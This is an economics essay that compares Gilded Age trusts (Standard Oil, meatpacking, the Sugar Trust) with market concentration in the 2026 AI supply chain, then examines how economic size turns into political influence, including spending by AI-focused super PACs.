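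Others think the railroads gave Standard rebates because its freight was cheaper to carry. The business historian Alfred Chandler credited Standard with economies of scale in refining and pipelines, and treated the rebates as its reward for saving the railroads money. Standard did save them money. Managers of the Lake Shore Railroad said a freight car took 30 days to go from Cleveland to New York and back, but with a guaranteed 60 cars of oil a day they could run whole trains of oil and cut the trip to 10 days. That would reduce the money tied up in cars from $900,000 to $300,000. Standard also provided tank cars, did its own loading and took on the risk of fire.

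Crane accepts that these savings could justify part of the rebates, but objects that nobody has shown that the discounts were in proportion to the savings. Standard needed other refiners' oil to fill 60 cars a day, so it had a weak claim to the whole discount. If its low rates had simply reflected low costs, it would not have needed to stop the railroads from giving discounts to others. Standard's own lawyers hardly used the efficiency argument. They told the court that rivals had been offered the same deals, which would mean that Standard was not a special customer.

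Drawbacks are harder still to explain as a reward for efficiency. The economists Michael Reksulak and William Shughart suggest that Standard's large shipments lowered the average cost of carrying everyone's oil, and that the railroads shared the savings with Standard. Standard said it was being paid to store other firms' oil in its New York warehouses. The New York Central paid it 18 cents a barrel for this, plus 10% of the freight. But storage costs don't depend on freight rates, and Crane points out that the 10% was a share of the official rate for Standard's own oil, so the railroad owed Standard the full amount even if it gave a rival a secret discount. Crane concludes that part of the drawback may have paid for real services while the rest worked as a hidden tax on competitors.

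In *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly*, Priest (2012) calls Granitz and Klein's theory the dominant one but finds none of the existing accounts satisfactory. He writes that Standard's success "is not well understood" and proposes an explanation based on dominance against competing cartels. Lamoreaux thinks Priest's evidence fits Granitz and Klein's theory.

The dates suggest that Standard rose more by excluding rivals than by being efficient. It got its 90% share in the 1870s, but Lamoreaux notes that most of the advances Chandler describes came later. Efficiency better explains how the company kept its position once it was large and well run. Even Ida Tarbell, the journalist who did most to turn the public against Standard, devoted a chapter of her 1904 history to its merits. The chapter, reprinted by The Observatory as *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard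 Oil Company*, praises the company's well-placed plants, attention to the smallest expense and profitable by-products.

### Meatpacking and the division into good and bad trusts

In the 1870s fresh beef was still expensive and seasonal in eastern cities. Railroads carried live cattle from the Great Plains. The cattle had to be fed and watered on the way, and shippers paid freight on parts that nobody would buy. Many people saw that it would be cheaper to slaughter the cattle in the Midwest and send only the meat, but the meatpacker Gustavus Swift was the first to make this work. He developed a refrigerated railroad car with an engineer, bought rights to cut ice on the Great Lakes, and built ice stations along the line.

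The railroads had helped Standard, but most of them tried to stop Swift. They had invested in cattle cars and feeding stations, so they refused to carry his cars. He allied instead with the Grand Trunk, which had little invested in the old trade. Where wholesalers would not handle his beef, he sometimes sold it straight from the railroad car at very low prices. Only firms rich enough to build a similar system could keep up. By 1887 Swift and three others supplied about 85% of the dressed beef sold between states.

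These firms grew through innovation, and buyers got better beef for less money. But by the late 1880s they were fixing prices to stop them from falling. After a court injunction ended their pool in 1902, the three largest jointly owned the National Packing Company, which adjusted its output to keep prices steady across the industry.

President Theodore Roosevelt wanted to distinguish trusts that did good from those that did evil, and Congress created a Bureau of Corporations in 1903 to investigate them. Its 1905 report on meatpacking largely cleared the companies. The investigators collected data on revenues and costs, found prices reasonable and profits not excessive, and argued that local butchers and possible newcomers kept the packers in check. They did not examine complaints that the packers ruined small merchants, or the purpose of the National Packing Company, although they conceded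 it gave its owners a strong common interest. Public criticism was so fierce that Roosevelt ordered a supplement, which the Bureau never produced.

Lamoreaux concludes that firms mix strategies, and that a single practice may both save money and shut out competitors. The packers later bought stakes in the stockyards where farmers sold their cattle. The purchases may have made the business more efficient, but they also gave the packers control over a place their rivals needed. Two economists who reviewed the government's charges sixty years later concluded that many could not be proved or disproved.

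Langlois goes further and thinks Roosevelt got good and bad trusts backwards. Roosevelt's favourite good trust was U.S. Steel, which stabilised prices and avoided innovation because it feared prosecution. Standard Oil, which Roosevelt prosecuted, competed far more aggressively. Langlois leaves out how Standard had acquired its position, but he is right that a trust may look well behaved because it has stopped trying to outdo its rivals. The distinction between good and bad works better for practices than for whole companies. Swift's refrigerated cars, for example, can be judged separately from his later price-fixing. Congress moved towards this approach in 1914, when it prohibited particular practices, such as certain kinds of discriminatory pricing, where they harmed competition.

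### Price wars in sugar

Standard's critics also accused it of predatory pricing, cutting prices to drive out rivals and then raising them again. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, asked whether the company had done this and called the usual story logically deficient. The tactic is expensive. If a firm with 90% of the market sells at a cent below cost, and rivals with the other 10% match it, the large firm loses nine times as much as they do. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) adds that the firm must later recover those losses by raising prices without attracting new competitors.

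The Sugar Trust is a better test of this because its marginal cost is known. Even with no rival at home, the company could not charge whatever it liked, because a high enough price would bring in foreign sugar. The tariff raised that limit. According to Econlib's *Refined Sugar and the Sugar Trust*, the tariff of 1883–1890 protected American refiners by about a cent a pound, or $1 per hundred pounds, roughly four times the 26 cents that refining later cost apart from the raw sugar. Henry Havemeyer, the company's president, admitted that in 1888 and 1894 he set the price so that no refined sugar would come in from Europe.

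High prices also attracted American competitors. Claus Spreckels opened a refinery in Philadelphia in December 1889, and a two-year price war followed. It ended when the company bought his plant and three other Philadelphia firms, which raised its share of capacity to 95% by April 1892. In 1896 Arbuckle Brothers, the country's leading coffee roaster, announced that it would refine sugar. The company bought a coffee roaster a few months later, and a price war in coffee began before Arbuckle had refined any sugar. When Arbuckle and another entrant, Doscher, started production in 1898, the company's share of capacity dropped from 88% to 77%. The price of sugar fell to cost or below and, apart from one respite, stayed there until 1900. Doscher then merged with two other refiners into a new firm that Havemeyer controlled, while Arbuckle remained in business.

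In a 2006 paper, Genesove and Mullin tested the view of some economic historians that these price wars were ordinary competition, in which prices should fall when new plants open. They compared price with marginal cost and found long periods when the margin was zero or negative. They also calculated the lowest margin that ordinary competition would have produced. This minimum was above zero because the small refiners together could not supply the whole market, so the company could always have sold to the remaining customers above cost. Actual margins were below this minimum, and the result held when they assumed that refining cost nothing except the raw sugar.

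The timing of the price wars also suggests that the company weighed the cost of predation. Genesove and Mullin measure that cost as the amount the company lost for each dollar the entrant lost. The cost was higher in summer, when people made preserves and demand for sugar was strong, and both wars eased in the summer.

But most entrants made money overall, even counting the years of the price wars. Some profited without refining any sugar. In 1895 Adolph Segal built a refinery and sold it to the company before it began production. The company moved the machinery to its other plants and used the building for storage. Because the price wars also made rivals cheaper to buy, the company could recover some of its losses without raising the price of sugar much. The condition in the Cato Institute's article is therefore too narrow.

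A single number can show how far the company's pricing fell short of a monopolist's. Genesove and Mullin get it by multiplying the Lerner index by the elasticity of demand. The result, θ, is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. It is 1/n when n equal firms each choose their output independently. On the straight-line demand curve in their 2006 paper, which reaches zero sales at a price of $6.33, the formula becomes

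θ = (P − MC) / (6.33 − P)

At the average price of $4.03 and marginal cost of $3.81, θ is 0.22 / 2.30, or about 0.10. Ten equal firms would have produced the same θ, although one company usually had more than 80% of the capacity in the eastern market. The average includes the price wars, so outside them the company behaved somewhat more like a monopolist than this figure implies.

Most of the large combinations formed in the merger wave of 1896–1904 also lost market share to newcomers when they raised prices. This took longer in sugar, partly because few people could enter the industry. Most entrants had sold a refinery to the trust in 1887 or were close relatives of someone who had. A refinery cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million, took a year or more to build and had almost no other use.

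### Harms that prices miss

With good data on costs, prices can show that buyers paid too much, or that a firm kept the savings from its own improvements, as Standard probably did in the 1880s. Prices are much less useful for detecting harms to anyone other than the buyer. If Standard paid oil producers less than competing refiners would have, that hurt the producers without necessarily raising the price of lamp oil. Western ranchers similarly complained that they had only a few large packers to sell to.

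Prices also do not show why a competitor failed. The butchers who lost their trade to refrigerated beef and the Cleveland refiners who sold to Rockefeller both saw their businesses lose value while their product got cheaper. The butchers lost to a better way of supplying meat, but Rockefeller had freight rates that the refiners could not have matched by refining better. Historians need contracts, freight bills and testimony to tell these cases apart.

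Prices leave out products that nobody developed. Steel buyers in the 1900s could see that U.S. Steel kept its prices steady, but not what a bolder company would have sold them. The same problem arises when a product is free. Langlois defends today's technology companies partly on the ground that they offer some services for free. That is good evidence that users are not overcharged in money, but it doesn't show whether rivals had a fair chance to offer something better. The price of oil also would not have shown Standard's power over legislators and prosecutors.

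## How concentrated the AI industry is by the same measures

AI depends on a chain of markets, and concentration has to be measured separately in each. Nvidia and a few rivals design AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to train and run models, and other companies build applications on those models.

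According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI compute. The Nvidia figure is plausible, but the compute figure appears too high.

### Chip design and manufacture

The 83% may come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from company accounts and analysts' estimates. That share alone adds 6,889 points (83²) to the HHI for AI chips, nearly four times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

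Other estimates are higher. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) put Nvidia's share of the graphics processors used to train models at 92%, and *AI processor sales are moving all the needles* (Peddie) puts the share of one firm out of 108 at 95%. Much of the difference probably comes from how the market is defined. Google and Amazon design AI chips that are not graphics processors, so a count of graphics processors leaves out two of Nvidia's main rivals. In China, where the government pushes data centres to buy local chips, Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share below 60%.

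Measuring by value also raises Nvidia's share, because its chips are expensive. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000 and has about two-thirds of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which sells for more than $20,000. The same computing power therefore costs about $6,000 in Amazon's chips and $20,000 in Nvidia's. If each company supplied half of the computing power bought worldwide, Nvidia would have 77% of the sales by value.

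Nvidia's high prices are evidence of market power. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 75% in the quarter that ended in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). If production cost is close to marginal cost, Nvidia charges about four times its marginal cost and has a Lerner index of about 0.75, compared with an average of a little over 0.05 for the Sugar Trust.

Fixed costs, the complication in the Kodak case, explain little of this margin. Nvidia spends heavily on research, but Tech Monitor reports operating expenses of only $7.6 billion on revenue of $81.6 billion. After production costs and operating expenses, Nvidia still had $53.5 billion, or 66% of its revenue. A shortage of chips probably explains more of the margin. When factories can't make enough, buyers bid up the price, and even a seller with many competitors can charge far more than production costs.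 Nobody knows how much of Nvidia's margin would disappear if supply caught up.

Stead and Hobbs give no date for TSMC's 90% share. A 90% share means an HHI of at least 8,100, though any market limited to the most advanced chips would have few competitors. TSMC also receives a smaller part of the spending on AI chip components than its share might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculations, stayed at around 13–14% of that spending from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

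TSMC may be harder to replace than Nvidia, because buyers who switch from Nvidia to Google's or Amazon's chips still depend on it. TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Amazon's chips use its packaging.

### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The first three owned about 55%. Stead and Hobbs, who count three companies rather than five, may have confused AI compute with cloud computing in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that Google, Microsoft and Amazon control two-thirds of the cloud market, but this includes ordinary data storage and other services that have little to do with AI.

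Google is the largest owner of AI chips, with about 25% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft has about 17%, Amazon and Meta about 12% each, and Oracle about 5%. These five shares give an HHI of roughly 1,230. Even if owners with 5% each held the remaining 29%, the index would be under 1,400.

Cloud sales give a similar result. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* reports estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each:

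26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 2² = 1,342

Smaller companies would add at most about 50 points, so neither compute ownership nor cloud computing is highly concentrated by the American merger thresholds. Over the year, Amazon lost three percentage points of the cloud market, Microsoft lost one and Google gained three, leaving their combined share about one point lower at 61%. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) gave 67% for the previous quarter, but that figure probably refers to a narrower market.

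For a frontier developer, the market is more concentrated than the index suggests. A small business can rent servers from dozens of companies, but few can supply the enormous data centres that Anthropic needs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, sometimes from competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, which develops the rival Grok models. The SpaceXAI payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

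The developers do not yet use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. But the two companies' share is growing. Suppose it starts at 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. After t years their share is

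20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. The two companies would soon run out of other people's compute to take over, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips.

### How long a lead in models lasts

The first premise of the argument about AI looks weakest for models. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many tests into one score, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson reported in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about four months. The Sugar Trust, by comparison, stayed far ahead of every other refiner even during its price wars.

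Some developers have also kept up without owning much compute. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, and their share has fallen. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips and data centres they rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts smuggling could close much of the gap.

Frequent changes of leader do not rule out a large lead later. An index of released models omits models that companies keep for their own use. The record also comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. If AI research began to compound, as proponents of the argument expect, a seven-week lead might grow into a much longer one.

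A market can change leaders often and still have few sellers. In 2025 Frey credited Microsoft and OpenAI with about 70% of the commercial market for language models. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $67 billion a year. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If those figures are right, the two companies are now about equal. Two companies with 30% of sales each are enough to bring the HHI to 1,800 (2 × 30²). Anthropic and OpenAI's competitors would need combined sales of more than $90 billion a year to keep the index below that. Google doesn't report sales of its Gemini models separately, so outsiders can't calculate the index accurately, but the market is probably highly concentrated.

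No single market share can describe AI applications, because a chatbot, a search engine and a programming tool don't compete for the same customers, and many users pay nothing. Google's Gemini app has a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*, but that doesn't measure its share of sales. Many companies buy models to use in their own work or products. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that over 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, though the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue over nine months.

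### Falling prices and uneven profits

Researchers disagree about how fast the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes a factor of about three to better algorithms.

As with lamp oil, a falling price does not show that sellers lack market power. The price that has fallen is for performance that earlier models had already reached. A customer who needs the best current model may pay as much as before, even if last year's best is now cheap. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips, one of the developers' main costs, had risen by about 30% that year.

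Profits differ widely along the chain:

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, 83% | at least 6,889 | Nvidia, 66% |
| Advanced chip manufacture | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | — |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, 26% | about 1,340–1,390 | Google Cloud, 36% |
| Models | OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly equal | probably above 1,800 | Anthropic, −4% |

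Nvidia's margin covers the quarter to April 2026, Google Cloud's covers the third quarter, and Anthropic's covers the first half of the year. Anthropic lost $8.06 billion from operations on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, but it made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted margin of 11% in the third. Its low margin in the table may reflect the cost of growing fast as much as competition from other developers.

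### Deals that could shut rivals out

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 18 million users and at least 3 million models, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds nothing to the HHI for chips, because Hugging Face doesn't design them. The concern is that Nvidia's rivals need the site to reach developers. If popular models on it worked first or best with Nvidia's chips, another company's chips would be harder to sell even at a lower price. Meatpackers gained a similar position when they bought into the stockyards. The Reuters report *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, published by NDTV, says Justice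 Department officials have asked whether Nvidia could "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep the site open to every kind of chip.

Investigators have also explored whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. Suppose a cloud company needs 100,000 chips and can get only 60,000. It might drop a better or cheaper brand of networking equipment to get the other 40,000. The maker of that equipment would lose the sale for a reason unrelated to its product, as independent refiners did when railroads gave rebates to Standard Oil. Nobody has shown that Nvidia allocated chips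 this way, and the investigation may never lead to a lawsuit.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX was about OpenAI's refusal to supply a competitor. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several developers, for $60 billion. Later that month OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

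OpenAI also sells programming tools, so it had a commercial as well as a contractual reason to weaken Cursor. But it never cut off access. It extended the deadline, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, will get more of OpenAI's models than before. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. One likely reason is that Cursor's users could have switched to another developer's models, leaving OpenAI with fewer sales and Cursor still in business. An application that relied on one model would have been much worse off.

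### Access to the strongest capabilities

Market shares measure what a company sells, but a developer may keep its most powerful capabilities off the market. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic also restricts some uses of its models through what it calls trusted access programmes.

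There are good safety reasons for such limits, since a model that can find serious software flaws can help criminals as well as the people trying to fix those flaws. But the limits make market share a poor guide to who could use AI to seize power. If ten developers each have a tenth of sales, the HHI is 1,000, which suggests healthy competition. The index is still 1,000 if only one of the ten has a model that can break into military networks and only its senior staff can use that model without restrictions.

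A better measure would be the number of independent groups with a given capability and how long the next group takes to get it. Rivals may match Astra quickly, but if they restrict their own models in the same way, only three or four companies will have the capability. Open models would spread it much more widely. Their four-month lag is in general performance, though, and their lag in hacking could be shorter or longer.

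### Developers' revenue and world output

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning revenue at a rate of about $137 billion a year. That is roughly an eighth of 1% of world output, which is a little over $100 trillion. Hadshar suggested that about half of world output might one day go to AI labour. For the two companies to receive that much, their revenue would have to grow about 400-fold.

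Even an eighth of 1% overstates the developers' size, because output statistics count only the value that each business adds to what it buys from others, and a large part of the developers' revenue goes to their suppliers. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its $16.3 billion revenue.

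The companies are growing much faster than the world economy, though. Anthropic's revenue rose by 45% between the second and third quarters. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass 1% of today's world output in under two years and 50% in about four and a half. But growth has already slowed from almost 150% the quarter before. A 45% rise to $16.8 billion means that second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter. At the earlier growth rate, third-quarter revenue would have been $28.6 billion.

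The money going into AI is much larger than these revenues. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It concludes that the leading developers can't keep increasing their compute at the recent pace for many more years unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

### Rivalry among models and control of their inputs

Some critics think competition between models distracts from the companies that supply them all. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) presents the economist Cecilia Rikap's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rule modern capitalism because almost every other firm has to pay them to stay competitive. The AI Now Institute, another critic of the large technology companies, argues that cloud providers are best placed to win the AI race because developers need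 more and more compute.

The pattern of profits gives this view some support. Model developers compete hard, while Nvidia keeps two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit. This resembles Granitz and Klein's account of oil, in which transport was the stage worth monopolising. Frey notes that the largest companies have also bought stakes in promising AI start-ups. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so some apparent rivals share an investor, which the HHI does not measure.

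But the evidence is better for Nvidia and TSMC than for Rikap's three cloud companies. Together the three have 61% of cloud sales, and their shares have been shifting. Their high combined share is not evidence that they are a cartel. Nvidia's position is not secure either. Epoch AI finds that about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from four or five very large customers. Two of them, Google and Amazon, already make their own chips.

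Whether the companies that control AI's inputs can also control its developers depends on how easily the developers can change suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI rents from at least five cloud companies, so no single cloud company could immediately shut either of them down. But neither has a comparable alternative to TSMC. The shortage of computing capacity also weakens the developers' position, because a cloud company that drops a developer can quickly rent its chips to someone else, while the developer may wait months or years for new data centres.

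## How economic size becomes political influence

The second premise of the argument about AI is that a company far ahead of its rivals can turn its lead into wealth and political influence. But a rich company won't necessarily pay to influence the government, because it may hope that another company will pay for a rule that helps them both.

### Why large firms lobby and small firms let them

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson analysed why firms may not pay for something that would benefit them all. Suppose a new rule would be worth $100 million to an industry and cost $5 million to win. Every firm would benefit, including those that paid nothing. A firm that gets 10% of the gain receives $10 million, so it will pay the whole cost alone and still come out $5 million ahead. A firm that gets 1% would lose $4 million by doing the same. In an industry of 100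 such firms, all would be better off if each paid $50,000, but each would do better still if the other 99 covered the cost, so the industry may never get its rule.

In general, a firm with a share s of a gain G will pay a cost C alone if

s > C / G

which here means a share above 5%. If ten of the 1% firms merged, the new firm would pass this threshold, so a merger can create a lobbyist where there was none. Absolute size matters too. If the rule were worth $1 billion, each of the 100 small firms would gain $10 million and would pay alone, although the industry's HHI would still be only 100.

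The people who lose from a rule face the same problem, but worse. If the rule costs 100 million customers $1.50 each, they lose $150 million in total, which is more than the industry gains, but none of them will spend a day fighting over $1.50.

Because lobbying doesn't always work, a firm must expect a larger share of the industry's gain before it will lobby alone. If spending $5 million raises the chance of winning a rule worth $100 million to the industry by only ten percentage points, the expected gain is $10 million, and a firm will pay the full cost only if it expects more than half of that gain. Olson's argument therefore predicts that large firms will lobby much more where money is effective than where it isn't.

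Farmers' political success is an obvious problem for Olson's argument. He answered that some organisations offer their members benefits that outsiders can't get. American farmers joined farm bureaus partly for practical services, and their dues also paid for lobbying.

A firm can also benefit from a rule it did nothing to win. The Sugar Trust got most of the benefit of the 1883 sugar tariff, but it formed four years later, so it can't have lobbied for the tariff.

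### How money and influence reinforce each other

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a firm more ability and more need to influence politics. The firm has monopoly profits to spend, and it has to protect them from new competitors and regulators. If it succeeds, those profits can pay for more influence. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to dominate Florence.

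Whether such a loop grows or fades depends on how much profit each dollar of influence protects. Suppose a firm has $100 million of monopoly profit and spends a tenth of any new profit on politics. If each dollar protects another $5 of profit, the first $10 million protects $50 million, the next $5 million protects $25 million, and the firm's total profit approaches $200 million. If each dollar protects $20, every round is twice as large as the last, and the loop grows until something else stops it. Zingales thinks a country's campaign finance laws, its press and the independence of its courts affect how easily money becomes power.

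Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya (2022) found another possible limit. Their *Market Competition and Political Influence* models firms that compete under rules set by a politician while trying to influence those rules. In the model, market power and political power reinforce each other until one firm becomes so dominant that its interests and the politician's diverge. This may be because a firm with no serious rivals needs less protection, so the politician has less to offer it. The divergence does not necessarily help customers, because the politician's response can make the market even less efficient. The model shows that such a limit can exist, but not whether any particular industry has reached it.

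### What Standard Oil got for its money

Standard Oil's documented political influence was more modest than a 1904 cartoon suggests. The cartoon, reproduced in the American Economic Association's *The curse of bigness* (2019), shows the company as an octopus with tentacles around a state house and the United States Capitol and another reaching for the White House.

Lamoreaux reports that Standard gave $250,000 to a fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Marcus Hanna, the Republican Party boss in Ohio, ran the fund. Bryan lost, but nobody can say whether he would have won without Standard's donation.

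Hanna had earlier tried to protect Standard from Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, who was suing to dissolve the company. In one surviving letter, he described Watson as in line for promotion within the party and warned him that "the identification of your office with litigation of this character is a great mistake".

The bribery charges are much less certain. A later attorney general said that Watson had repeatedly been offered bribes to drop the case, a claim Lamoreaux considers difficult to substantiate. Critics also accused Standard of bribing Ohio legislators to send Henry Payne, the father of its treasurer, to the United States Senate. State legislatures chose senators at the time, so a briber had to win over only a few dozen people. Ohio's legislature investigated and found troubling but inconclusive evidence. Historians can't treat the charges as fact, but the lack of proof doesn't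 clear the company, since people who pay bribes try not to leave records.

Watson ignored the threats and won in 1892, but his victory had little effect. The court could have revoked Standard's charter but didn't, and the company kept its monopoly by moving to New Jersey. Standard had failed to influence Ohio's attorney general, but it needed only one state with favorable laws. The Supreme Court didn't break up the company until almost two decades after Watson's win.

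### Mergers, lobbying and sales

Large firms lobby more than small ones, but that alone doesn't show that size causes lobbying. A firm in a heavily regulated industry may have good reasons both to grow and to lobby.

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tried to separate these explanations by studying American mergers between 1999 and 2017. They compared the merging firms' combined lobbying spending before a merger with the merged firm's spending afterwards. Spending rose and stayed higher, even though a merged firm could save money by closing one of its two lobbying offices. Trade associations also lobbied more after mergers in their industries. The evidence that mergers increase campaign contributions was weaker.

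Olson's argument predicts this, because the merged firm gets a larger share of the benefit from any favourable rule. Firms might instead be lobbying officials to approve the merger itself, but that should produce only a temporary rise. It is harder to rule out that firms merge and lobby for the same reason, such as an expected change in regulation. The study also measures only what firms spend on influence, not how much influence they get.

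In *The Effects of Firms' Lobbying on Resource Misallocation* (2018), Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim examined the other half of Zingales's loop, whether lobbying makes firms larger. To do this, they looked for differences in political influence that did not come from the firms' size. They estimated that a 10% increase in a firm's lobbying raised its revenue by 3% in the short run.

The estimate implies that an extra $100,000 of lobbying would bring in $30 million of sales for a firm that has sales of $1 billion and spends $1 million on lobbying. Even if only a tenth of that were profit, the firm would get back 30 times the extra spending. If such returns were widely available, firms would lobby far more than they do. The estimate may be right for the firms whose influence happened to change, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every firm.

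### When firms work against each other

Firms often want different things from the government, so one firm's lobbying may cancel out another's. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues through the US federal government for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). The side with more money did not reliably win. Rich and poor groups often worked together against similarly mixed coalitions. On most issues, policy did not change.

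That finding is less reassuring than it may sound. Existing policy may already favour the groups that won earlier fights, and those groups benefit when nothing changes. Rivals can also agree on some issues. Two oil companies that disagree about pipeline rules may both want lower oil taxes, and then neither will oppose the other on taxes.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026

Since 2010, American companies and rich individuals have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Two networks of these committees, Leading the Future and Public First, fought over AI regulation before the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general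 election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Standard Oil could escape Ohio's corporate law by moving to New Jersey. AI developers want customers in every state, so a strict law in New York is a problem for them wherever they are based. This helps explain why part of the industry wants one federal law.

The Leading the Future network resembles Olson's case of a few large beneficiaries who pay for everyone. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists donations of $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. These donations make up nearly all of the $75.98 million that the network's lead committee had raised by 14 October, according to official figures in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

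Public First's money is harder to trace because its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that need not name its donors. The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections, but a donation for other purposes can free other donors' money for campaigning. The Public First super PAC raised only $4.91 million by the end of September. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists donations of about $3.15 million from six people at Anthropic, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

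Critics suspect that the rules Anthropic favours would benefit its business, a possible case of regulatory capture. But the companies at least spent their money on opposing sides.

### How much the networks spent

The totals depend on what is counted. Leading the Future's lead committee paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, which then spent it, so adding the transfers to the later spending would count the same dollars twice. The safest measure is independent expenditure, money that a committee reports to the Federal Election Commission as spending for or against a particular federal candidate.

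| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditure | $37.3 million | $23.3 million by 22 October |
| Broader estimate | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $13.2 million for |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The first and third rows come from Citation Needed's tracker, including its page *Public First*. The other rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's $63 million is the group's own figure. The broader estimates probably include issue advertising and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

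Even the broader estimates add up to only $117 million, less than 0.1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn in a year at their September rate. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

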